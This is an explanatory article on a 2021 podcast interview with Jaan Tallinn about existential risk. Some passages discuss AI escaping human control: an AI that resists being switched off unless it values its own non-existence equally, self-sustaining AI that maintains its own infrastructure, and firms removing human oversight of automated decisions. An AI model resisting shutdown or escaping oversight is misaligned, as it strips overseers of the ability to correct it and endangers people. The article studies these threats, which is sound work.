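# Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century (2021 interview)

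## What was the 2021 conversation, and what did Tallinn think humanity lacked?

*Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* is a podcast interview about how this century could go badly wrong for humanity and what might prevent it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the 87-minute recording on 21 April 2021. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build the internet-calling service Skype, and he is one of the institute's founders. The host, Lucas Perry, mostly asked him to explain his views rather than challenging them. According to the institute's timestamps, they discussed humanity's general weaknesses for the first quarter of an hour, then ranked the dangers it faces. The longest part, from about the 36th minute to the 65th, is about AI: what adopting it means, Tallinn's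 investments in it, and competition between companies and states. Most of the rest covers life extension, a dispute among AI researchers, and Tallinn's philanthropy.

Tallinn became interested in AI risk through reading. According to Popular Science's 2018 profile, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he found an essay by the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007, wrote a program to put Yudkowsky's thousand-odd articles in order, and spent most of a year reading them. The two met in 2009. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and the Future of Life Institute followed a couple of years later. A biography for a Singapore government conference, SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), adds that he was an investor director of the AI company DeepMind and served on the European Commission's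 expert group on AI. He was reading Yudkowsky before he invested in DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis he has known only since about 2011. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reverses this order by tracing Tallinn's alarm to the investment.

The conversation came ten months after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 and nineteen months before the company released ChatGPT. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the best language models of 2019 as barely coherent and those of early 2023 as fluent and widely knowledgeable. Tallinn spoke midway through that change, before most of his listeners had used such a system.

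An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

### Intelligence and the margin for error

Perry began by asking what humanity most needed to improve. Tallinn said he wished people were more intelligent, which he called a cop-out answer. He described humans as "minimum viable" builders of superintelligence, borrowing the phrase from startups, where a minimum viable product is the crudest version that works. A slightly less intelligent species could not build such a machine, and a much more intelligent one would probably have built it already. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written on the website Edge that human brain power is arguably the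 main limit on the development of civilisation, and that people can raise this limit. Tallinn accepted something like this, but also worried about what happens when a species is only just intelligent enough to build superintelligence.

The worry also assumes that an unaligned AI is easier to build than an aligned one. Tallinn called this very plausible but did not argue for it. The usual reason is that an aligned system must meet every requirement of a capable system and also be aligned. If that takes any extra ability, a civilisation that starts building superintelligence as soon as it can will get an unaligned one. Tallinn therefore wanted to "increase the margin of error" first. Perry asked whether he meant decrease it, but Tallinn was using the phrase as engineers do, for the over-engineering that lets parts of a system fail without a catastrophe.

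The argument is valid, but "ability" could mean the intelligence of individuals or what a whole civilisation can do. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, while knowledge, instruments and the number of researchers have grown enormously. If ability belongs to the whole civilisation, alignment research can supply some of the missing margin without anyone becoming more intelligent. Tallinn asked for more time for that research near the end of the interview. More intelligent people would also reach *a* sooner, so raising intelligence makes the outcome safer only if people have the restraint not to build until they reach *a* + *d*.

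Tallinn still thought that intelligence augmentation might be a net positive, though it had its own risks. The version he took most seriously was uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer and running it there. Elon Musk's company Neuralink aims to let brains and machines exchange more data, but Tallinn thought the brain's slow speed was the larger handicap, and that only uploads running faster than biological brains could keep up with AI. Perry suggested that enhanced humans could build a safe general AI, the AI could help create uploads, and the uploads could then check the AI again. Tallinn agreed that this might be safer than the default path, but he did not expect it to happen because he thought AI built from scratch would arrive before anyone could upload a person.

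Tallinn based this on what AI developers were telling him. They were training "black boxes", systems they did not understand internally, and saw no diminishing returns from adding computing power. Diminishing returns would have suggested that the field was missing some basic idea and that humanity still had time to prepare. Without them, progress depends on how fast computing power grows, so Tallinn measured humanity's remaining time in processor cycles rather than years. He pointed out that evolution had produced something stronger than itself without any understanding. He accepted that progress might stall again but doubted it would, now that AI made money.

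Events have so far followed the order he predicted. No laboratory has uploaded a human mind, and Tallinn said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold in late April 2026 that he still saw no sign of AI progress stopping. If he had to bet, he would say that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, is enough to go all the way.

### Coordination, or why nobody just turns it off

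In a coordination problem, each party acts on its own incentives and helps produce an outcome that all would prefer to avoid. Tallinn introduced the idea through a question people often used to ask him: if AI frightens you, why not just turn it off? He replied with a comparison to nuclear weapons. The transcript garbles the line, but he later made clear that people who fear nuclear war cannot simply remove the danger, because their countries are competing with others.

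Two rival states can both stay armed even though both would be better off if they disarmed. Suppose each state scores 3 if it alone is armed, 2 if both disarm, 1 if both stay armed, and 0 if it alone is disarmed. Keeping its weapons gives a state 1 instead of 0 if its rival stays armed, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival disarms. Both therefore keep their weapons, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 2. States do occasionally disarm alone. South Africa dismantled its handful of bombs around 1990, but it had no nuclear-armed neighbour, so it was never in this position.

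On Manifold, Tallinn applied the same reasoning to AI companies. If one company slows down alone, it drops out of the race and the others continue. He said Hassabis once hoped to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind and then use it to work on safety. The plan failed when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because staff and ideas move between companies and keep any one of them from getting far ahead.

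The nuclear comparison explains why people might be unwilling to switch AI off, but it does not show whether they could, since a warhead cannot resist being dismantled. Tallinn had considered that problem by 2018, when he told Popular Science that an off switch works only if the AI places equal value on a world where it exists and one where it does not. By 2026 he had a simpler reply to people who would pull the plug, saying that humanity had tried this with COVID-19 and the virus was still circulating. He argues that humans can still shut AI down because it cannot yet build and maintain its own infrastructure, but that economic pressure is eroding this dependence. The AI case is also harder because a working model brings in revenue every day, unlike a missile in its silo, so its owner would lose money by switching it off even without a rival.

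Tallinn observed that a hive mind or a strict hierarchy would have no coordination problem, but humanity consists of many agents with roughly equal power. He credited the United Nations with some successes, such as protecting the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the chemicals that were damaging it. The treaty made it expensive to stay out by restricting trade in those chemicals with non-members, and richer members later made it cheaper to join by paying for poorer ones to convert their industries. Tallinn took a different lesson from the UN, which he placed at a little under a century old (it was 75). He said that most of the world's coordinating bodies predate the internet, and that newer technology might allow better ones.

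Tallinn was referring to the blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend under a shared rule. In Bitcoin, which started in 2009, computers compete to solve a puzzle for the right to add the next batch of entries. To rewrite an old entry, someone would have to outpace the combined work of all the other computers. Tallinn said that since about 2009, an entire civilisation has been able to agree on a piece of data without trusting anyone to look after it.

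That is a fair claim about records, so long as no one party controls most of the computing power. But blockchains would help less with coordination than Tallinn's enthusiasm suggests. Suppose rival AI companies wanted to cap the size of their training runs. A blockchain could prevent anyone from quietly changing the figures each company declared, but someone would still have to inspect the data centres to check them. The companies would also have to agree on the cap, which would be the main dispute. A program on the blockchain could provide some enforcement by holding a deposit from each company and forfeiting it after a reported breach, but a company would lose only its deposit, and the program couldn't physically shut down a data centre.

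In 2016 an attacker drained an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, another large blockchain. People disagreed bitterly about whether to reverse the theft, even though everyone could read the same entries. Most chose to reverse it, a minority refused, and the ledger split into two currencies. Still, reliable records matter for treaties, since parties that cannot check on each other seldom accept limits, and Tallinn claimed only that blockchains might "perhaps" help. He also had a financial interest in them. Kahn reported a few months before the interview that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency.

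### Memory, intuition and a quarrel among researchers

Perry turned next to the pandemic, which had arrived despite years of expert warnings. Tallinn blamed people's habit of judging how likely something is by searching their memory for examples. He called this recency bias, though psychologists usually call it the availability heuristic. He thought the habit worked tolerably well on the savannah but misleads people in a world that keeps changing. A disaster can therefore improve judgement by giving people an example to remember. Tallinn believed that people were in some sense saner after the Second World War than before, and he called COVID-19 a "minimum viable global catastrophe", one just severe enough for people to learn the lesson. Perry feared that it had not been severe enough, which Tallinn agreed was very plausible.

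This hope has a gap, because people who remember a pandemic must still generalise from it to dangers that resemble it very little. They can never learn from a past human extinction, because nobody would be left to remember it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that extinction warnings about AI fail to mobilise people partly because people can't relate them to their own lives, avoid thinking about death, and have a poor feel for exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

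Tallinn admitted that his own instincts were no better. He said researchers had become much more willing to acknowledge that AI could be dangerous. Ten years earlier most had been dismissive, and now only some of the older ones pushed back. Yet code did not feel dangerous to him when he looked at it. Unlike aircraft engineers, who can picture crashes, programmers see only text on a screen. Five years later he told Manifold that his intuition was still "clueless" about the risk and that he slept well. Friends were urging him to train himself to feel more alarmed. He conceded that this would probably make him more effective but said he preferred not to.

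He also complained about rivalry between people who study the effects of AI already in use, such as face recognition, and people who study systems that do not exist yet. He had watched the two camps fight during his two years on the Commission's expert group. He said that the first camp accused the second of being captives of science fiction, and that the second replied that work on current systems would be irrelevant within a few years or decades. Tallinn wanted the two camps to divide the work, and named transparency as a subject both should care about.

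The group's own papers support Tallinn's account, but they also show that members disagreed about present dangers. In its draft guidelines of December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI described its passage on longer-term concerns, including AI that improves itself without supervision, as "highly controversial" among members. The members had also failed to agree on the whole section containing it, which dealt with covert AI, identification without consent, the scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons.

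Tallinn had not always been conciliatory. A Popular Science writer heard him tell a dinner companion, "I am not interested in near-term risks." The same article quoted Terah Lyons, then head of the industry-backed Partnership on AI, who warned of "building a world that we don't want to live in" if researchers neglected problems such as biased algorithms. She added that some of these problems are precursors of later ones. Tallinn was already giving money for a similar reason. Kahn records that he gave the London company Faculty AI cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and about $316,000 in March 2020 for work on bias, privacy and transparency. Tallinn said methods for explaining a medical system's decisions could also make it safer to deploy something smarter than people.

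Later research supports the idea of common ground. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, describes the divide as persistent but finds several research problems that the two fields share. One source of the hostility is the suspicion that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, and their concern about current problems stayed high even after they had read dramatic warnings. This answers the suspicion as it applies to public opinion, but researchers may still compete for grants and for space in guidelines.

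## Why did he rank AI above engineered pathogens, nuclear war and climate change?

Tallinn put AI first among existential risks, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody has yet identified, third. He left nuclear war and climate change off the list. He started from a test used in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members rate a problem's importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on it). They usually multiply the three ratings, so even a vast problem scores zero if nobody can make progress on it.

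Tallinn gave no scores, but he said AI ranked well ahead of the other risks. He also considered how soon each danger could arrive and whether solving it would help with the rest. He thought AI could end humanity within the next ten to fifty years, and that getting it right would make the other risks more manageable. Synthetic biology came second because laboratories were already doing it and he had heard no good argument that a species-ending pathogen was impossible. Earlier in the interview, he had pointed out that a pathogen cannot form a strategy, which gives people some advantage over it.

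AI safety is less neglected than it was. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) put one funder's spending on alignment-focused research at $336 million. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates harm from automated systems, and they think the field already gets too much money. AI could still be the most important problem on Tallinn's list, but an extra dollar probably achieves less now than when hardly anyone funded the work.

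### Killing 99% and killing everyone

Tallinn left out nuclear war because he expected enough people to survive to rebuild civilisation. Its worst effect would be nuclear winter, the cooling that follows if smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, and he thought between a thousand and a few million people would probably live through it. He still called nuclear war a huge catastrophic risk, and said he was speaking from the city of Tallinn, which was probably high on the target lists.

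This reasoning assumes that killing everyone is much worse than killing nearly everyone. Tallinn credited the idea to Bertrand Russell, and Perry correctly told him that it was Derek Parfit's. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most readers to disagree. His reason was that the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would leave 80 million, and killing them too would also prevent every later generation from existing.

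Some philosophers reply that nobody is harmed by never being born. If only people already alive count, a 10% chance of a war that kills half of humanity is worse than a 4% chance of extinction, and Tallinn's ranking could change. Loi and colleagues object that even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a nearly endless future, would outweigh any present concern, including human rights. That is a good objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but Tallinn does not think the probability is tiny. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, he told the BBC in December 2026 that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if humans fail to keep AI under control. Anyone who agreed with him would put AI first for the sake of people alive today.

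The claim that survivors could rebuild is less secure. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose judgement Tallinn was relying on, discussed it in *The Precipice* (2020), an earlier episode of the Future of Life Institute podcast. Ord noted that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, yet civilisation did not collapse. Unlike the plague, though, a nuclear winter would disrupt the climate and ruin harvests for years. A thousand survivors scattered over several continents might never meet. Ord guessed that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, but added that this was not clear.

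Tallinn's definition of existential risk also includes outcomes that people survive. Later in the podcast, while discussing life extension, he said that stable global totalitarianism would be an existential risk to the extent that it cut off humanity's potential. A regime that nobody could ever overthrow would do that. Whether a nuclear war is existential therefore depends partly on the kind of society the survivors build.

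Tallinn thought climate change was "very plausibly" an existential risk, but he left it out because he thought it probably wouldn't be one within fifty years. Perry mentioned possible chain reactions, such as warming that kills ocean phytoplankton and so alters the atmosphere. Tallinn judged the risk by when the disaster would happen, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so people may have to cut emissions now to prevent a disaster in 2120. Waiting makes sense only if AI will make the problem much easier to solve.

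### Ord's estimates and other people's

Tallinn recalled that Ord had put the existential risk from nuclear war at around 1% or less. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates it at about 0.1% over the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
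| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

Tallinn's top three are the same, but he had read the book, so this is weak confirmation. Only the estimate for natural risks rests on a long record. Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, from which Ord infers a natural risk below roughly 1 in 1,000 per century. If the risk were 1 in 100, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, compared with about 14% at 1 in 1,000. Nobody can do this calculation for AI or engineered viruses, and Loi and colleagues are right that estimates of those risks express personal judgement rather than observed frequencies.

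Those judgements differ enormously. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. People who think the danger is remote seldom make a career of working on it or get invited to such a meeting, so the median is a poor guide to expert opinion in general. The question also combined two outcomes, and one respondent put extinction itself below 10%.

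The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included "superforecasters", people with good forecasting records but no professional stake in the subject. They gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 3% from the tournament's AI experts. Like Tallinn, they ranked AI first, but they put nuclear war above engineered pathogens. Their low figure for AI is somewhat suspect, because they also gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

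### Two calculations about bombs

Tallinn called nuclear weapons humanity's first existential risk. He said that from the mid-1930s to the mid-1940s, nobody knew whether the planet would survive the first nuclear explosion. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a fission bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to Hans Bethe, the head of the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Tallinn remembered that the resulting report, LA-602, found a "3X margin".

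In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in LA-602. They asked whether burning air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Hot electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains that the "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production, so the reaction dies out if the factor is above 1. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than they expected. Even so, the factor never fell below about 1.6, according to their abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

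Tallinn's figure was therefore too high, though the factor fell that low only at temperatures far above what the bombs of the time could produce in a large enough volume of air. The physicists still wanted more research because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory showed that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

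Tallinn added that the physicists "messed up" their next important calculation, about thermonuclear yield. He was probably thinking of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Physicists had predicted about six megatons, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, but the bomb produced 15. The designers had dismissed a reaction involving an isotope of lithium, as FPRI (2015) notes. The isotope, lithium-7, made up much of the fuel, and fast neutrons split it to produce tritium, which fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

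Anyone who relies on a calculation should therefore allow for the chance that it is wrong. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put this formally in 2010:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Tallinn dismissed extinction by nuclear war "as far as people have calculated", but those calculations could be wrong. As an invented example, suppose they put the chance of extinction after a full-scale war at 1 in 1,000, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that they are badly wrong, in which case the chance of extinction is 1 in 10. The total chance is then 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 in 90. The possibility that a model is wrong can therefore add more risk than the model estimates.

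### Evolution, designers and the open third place

Tallinn thought humanity had been lucky with physics twice, because nuclear weapons are hard to build and one bomb cannot destroy the planet. Perry recalled Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon by microwaving sand. He then asked whether luck was the right word, since some species would presumably have evolved something so powerful already if it were easy to make.

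Tallinn replied that no species has evolved radio or firearms, nor, as far as he knew, chemical explosives. The bombardier beetle comes close, since it mixes chemicals in its abdomen and sprays the boiling mixture at attackers in a series of small explosions. But his general point is sound, because evolution works through small changes and each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. An engineer can plan ahead and build any number of prototypes that don't work.

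Perry then suggested that humanity had already found the easy technologies, so more powerful ones should be harder to reach. Tallinn answered that the difficulty depends on the technology people already have. Nobody could have built a quantum computer two hundred years ago, and a nuclear weapon is easier to build now than it was a century ago. He acknowledged that governments could make dangerous technologies harder to build by agreeing to restrict them. His point about existing technology answers Perry's reason for expecting unknown dangers to be hard to create, but it does not show that any easy ones exist. As evidence that they might, Tallinn noted that AI risk and synthetic biology are both less than a hundred years old as ideas, so another such danger could well appear in the next hundred.

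He used the same contrast to explain his fear of engineered pathogens. Natural selection favours a virus that spreads, and a virus that kills its hosts too quickly may die out. Evolution therefore has no tendency to make a virus that kills everyone, but a person could try to design one. That would be very hard, because the pathogen would have to reach isolated communities and overcome natural differences in resistance, and the designer could hardly test it on people first. Tallinn admitted that he knew far less about biology than about computers and would defer to experts. Nobody has proved that such a pathogen is impossible, which is a reason to study the risk but not much evidence of how large it is.

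In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which Tallinn had not mentioned. The proteins in living things are built almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had earlier hoped to build a mirror bacterium themselves, thought that doing so was at least a decade away and asked others not to try.

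Mirror life belongs under synthetic biology, so it does not take Tallinn's third place, but it gives him a reason to keep that place open because the specialists closest to the work had been slow to see the danger. It also fits his argument about evolution, because no series of small, viable changes leads from an ordinary bacterium to its mirror image.

### Would solving AI solve the rest?

Tallinn called AI the only "meta-technology" among the main risks. He said that if humanity gets AI right, AI can help fix the others, while solving synthetic biology would still leave the AI problem. His ranking does not depend on this argument. On Ord's figures, removing the risk from unaligned AI would lower the total risk by ten percentage points. If aligned AI then removed all the risk from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, the total would fall by about seven more.

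Those seven points are available only if nothing goes wrong first, since aligned AI cannot prevent a pandemic that happens before it exists. Loi and colleagues criticise the plan of aligning superintelligence and then relying on it to solve everything else, which they say Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as "tempting". They object that the plan treats superintelligence as inevitable and leaves citizens little to decide. They also ask what happens if AI-designed fusion power arrives too late to prevent environmental damage. But Forethought also warns in that essay that some challenges will come before superintelligence can help. Both sides can therefore agree that other work must continue, but they disagree about how much of it can wait.

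The first two risks on Tallinn's list overlap, since terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. Bengio's panel also found early signs of the abilities AI would need to escape human control, though not yet at a level that would let it do so, and reported that experts disagreed about how likely such an escape was.

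Aligning an AI also doesn't settle who gets to use it. A system that perfectly obeyed a small group could help that group create the permanent totalitarian state that Tallinn counts as an existential risk. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing humans from seizing power with AI. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. One critic noted that widely read memos at the meeting had promoted work on human power seizure. Tallinn could reply that "getting AI right" includes deciding who controls it. The task would then involve politics as well as engineering, and would be much larger than alignment.

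### Are clock cycles the right measure of time?

Tallinn ranked AI first largely because of its urgency. He counted the time left in computer clock cycles because he expected AI to advance roughly in proportion to the computing power people put into it. On this view, faster chips leave less time to solve alignment.

The measure leaves out improvements in algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated these in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They modelled capability as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training computation, *k* is the benefit of adding more, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each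 year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that rate, the same amount of computation does 36 times as much after two years. Suppose dangerous AI requires a thousand times the computing power of today's largest training run, and developers quadruple their computing power every year. Without better algorithms, they would reach that level in about five years. If algorithms also improve sixfold a year, effective computing power grows 24-fold a year, and they would reach it in a little over two years.

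The sixfold figure is only a central estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, and their range is from no improvement to a factor of 50. An earlier study found a factor of three for 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60 for more recent models, but a commenter objected that a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3, account for most of the result.

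Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms account for a large part of the recent gains in capability, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Dina reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so these much stronger models used less than five times as much computation.

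Tallinn's measure still has some merit, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help only in large training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and model algorithmic progress as a result of spending on computing. They thereby assume that software could not keep improving itself without more hardware, which is one of the main points in dispute.

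Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. Doubling computing power alone would speed progress up by about 37%, and doubling labour alone by about 46%. That labour now includes AI systems, so a chip shortage would slow the search for better algorithms without stopping it.

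## What does it mean to call AI adoption delegation, and how well does the comparison hold?

A laboratory that hands research work to its own models is delegating, and Tallinn thought every other use of AI was delegation too. He told Perry to think of AI as an automated decision process. Adopting it means handing over decisions that people used to make, or that come too fast for people to make. The machines worried him because they are not human and because they become more competent over time while humans stay at roughly the same level.

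At the end of the interview, Tallinn turned this into an exercise based on the party game Taboo, in which players describe a word without saying it. The rationality community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, uses the same technique to check whether people mean the same thing by a word. Tallinn suggested replacing "AI" with "automated non-human decision-maker", and "AI adoption" with "delegation to non-human, increasingly competent machines". "The bank is adopting AI for mortgages" then becomes "the bank is delegating mortgages to non-human, increasingly competent machines", and a customer may well ask who can overrule them. Perry wanted a similar replacement for "AI alignment", but Tallinn didn't have one.

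Tallinn called his replacement description fairly neutral, but the phrase "increasingly competent" is a forecast. Someone who expects AI to stall soon would not accept it as part of the definition. The description also fits some uses of AI badly, since a student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis has hardly delegated a decision.

Perry asked about oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. Tallinn replied that an oracle still decides which sources to consult and which result to put first. If a doctor asks what might cause a rash and gets six possibilities, their order may affect which test the patient has first. This is a good answer, but it makes delegation a very wide category. A thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, so we can tell little about how dangerous a machine is from the fact that it makes decisions. Tallinn accepted that people also need to distinguish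 between the kinds of system they delegate to.

### How a firm drops its last human check

Tallinn thought that firms delegate to AI for the same reason they hire employees, which is to get more done before their competitors do. For example, a freight company might need ten hours to plan a delivery schedule, nine for staff to draw it up and one for a manager to check it. Skipping the check would save only a tenth of the time. If the company buys software that does the staff's work a hundred times faster, that work takes 5.4 minutes and the whole schedule takes about 65, including 60 for the manager's check. A rival that uses the same software and skips the check would finish in about a twelfth of the time.

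Each new version of the software makes fewer mistakes, so the manager finds less to correct. The manager may also get worse at finding mistakes, because the company no longer trains anyone to plan schedules by hand. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and that people will stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, even before the machines can do the work.

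The manager was also protecting people outside the company. A human planner might refuse to send lorries past a school at closing time, even if the added danger would cost the company nothing. Tallinn said big companies already do a lot of this kind of harm, but that it stays limited because humans take part in all their main decisions. A fully automated company would lose that restraint.

A company that cares only about its own costs will keep the check as long as *p* × *L* > *d*, where *p* is the chance that the check prevents a serious mistake, *L* is what the mistake would cost the company, and *d* is the cost of the delay. Harm to outsiders counts only if courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for it, as they sometimes do. After a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, California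 suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis the following year. Penalties like these work best when everyone can see the accident and knows whose machine caused it, and less well for small harms spread over millions of people.

Ten months before the interview, Critch and Krueger (2020) also treated the use of AI as delegation in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They chose the word "delegation" partly because it let them discuss AI without assuming that it has beliefs or desires. They defined an AI system as one or more automated decision-making units. They thanked Tallinn for editorial feedback, and he called Critch a friend in the interview, but this does not show who had the idea first.

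Critch and Krueger pay more attention than Tallinn does to the number of parties involved. Even if one institution learns to delegate safely to one powerful system, they expect others to demand a share in it, its makers to sell copies, and rivals to build their own. Many systems would then react to one another, and the result could be harmful even if each did what its owner asked. Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs helped make American share prices plunge within minutes.

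Tallinn also mentioned automated trading as already too fast for humans to follow. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators made exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far, which shows that people can limit fast machines without checking every decision. The rule works because the trades go through exchanges that regulators control, but most decisions that companies might hand to AI don't pass through a similar central point.

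### From indifferent machines to an uninhabitable planet

Tallinn expected almost any existential catastrophe to be an environmental problem. An asteroid would kill most of its victims by changing the conditions they need to live, and he thought AI would do the same once it was powerful enough to re-engineer the planet. People send robots into space and radioactive areas because robots do not need the conditions that humans do. He said a temperature change of 100 degrees would be trivial on an astronomical scale but would kill every human. He thought lethal changes to the atmosphere would probably come first.

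Waste heat gives an idea of how much industry this might take. Human energy use releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by roughly 3 °C. Energy use would have to grow about a hundredfold for its heat alone to have the same effect, assuming the energy came from fuels or reactors. At 2% growth a year, that would take more than two centuries. If factories built more factories and doubled their energy use every year, it would take under seven years, and three more doublings would bring the warming to around 24 °C.

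No one in this example wants to kill humans, but the example requires that the machines can expand without humans and that humans can't stop the expansion. Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop it. They add that such a system need not be more intelligent than humans in general. A virus can kill a much more complex organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

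Indifferent machines would kill people only if they had some reason to change the air or the climate. Critch and Krueger think that a prepotent system that transformed the planet without trying to keep it safe for people would probably be fatal to humans. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. They add that any particular route to extinction may be unlikely, but there are many of them.

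That condition is important because developers do make an effort and don't want to die. Critch and Krueger agree that more safety work would lower the risk, but they say nobody has a rigorous theory for calculating by how much.

### A company with nobody in it

In 2026 Tallinn took the story of the automated firm further. He asked Manifold's listeners to imagine an AI company that keeps replacing its staff until even the chief executive is a machine, and then goes on developing AI with no humans left. Other companies follow, and the economy gradually shifts from serving people to serving AI. Robots build and guard the data centres, which outcompete farms for land, and people may starve.

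Tallinn thought this exact sequence was probably unlikely because it had so many steps, but he found it easy to understand. His main concern was self-sustaining AI, meaning AI that can maintain, build and improve its own infrastructure without human help. Such an AI might not need companies or money. He said that grass grows without an economy and that humans do not trade with ants. To be self-sustaining, machines would have to run and repair the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on.

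Kulveit, Krueger (Critch's co-author on the 2020 report) and colleagues apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. If AI did the work, wages would disappear and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. All this could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or a plot by machines, and even if each system did what its owner intended.

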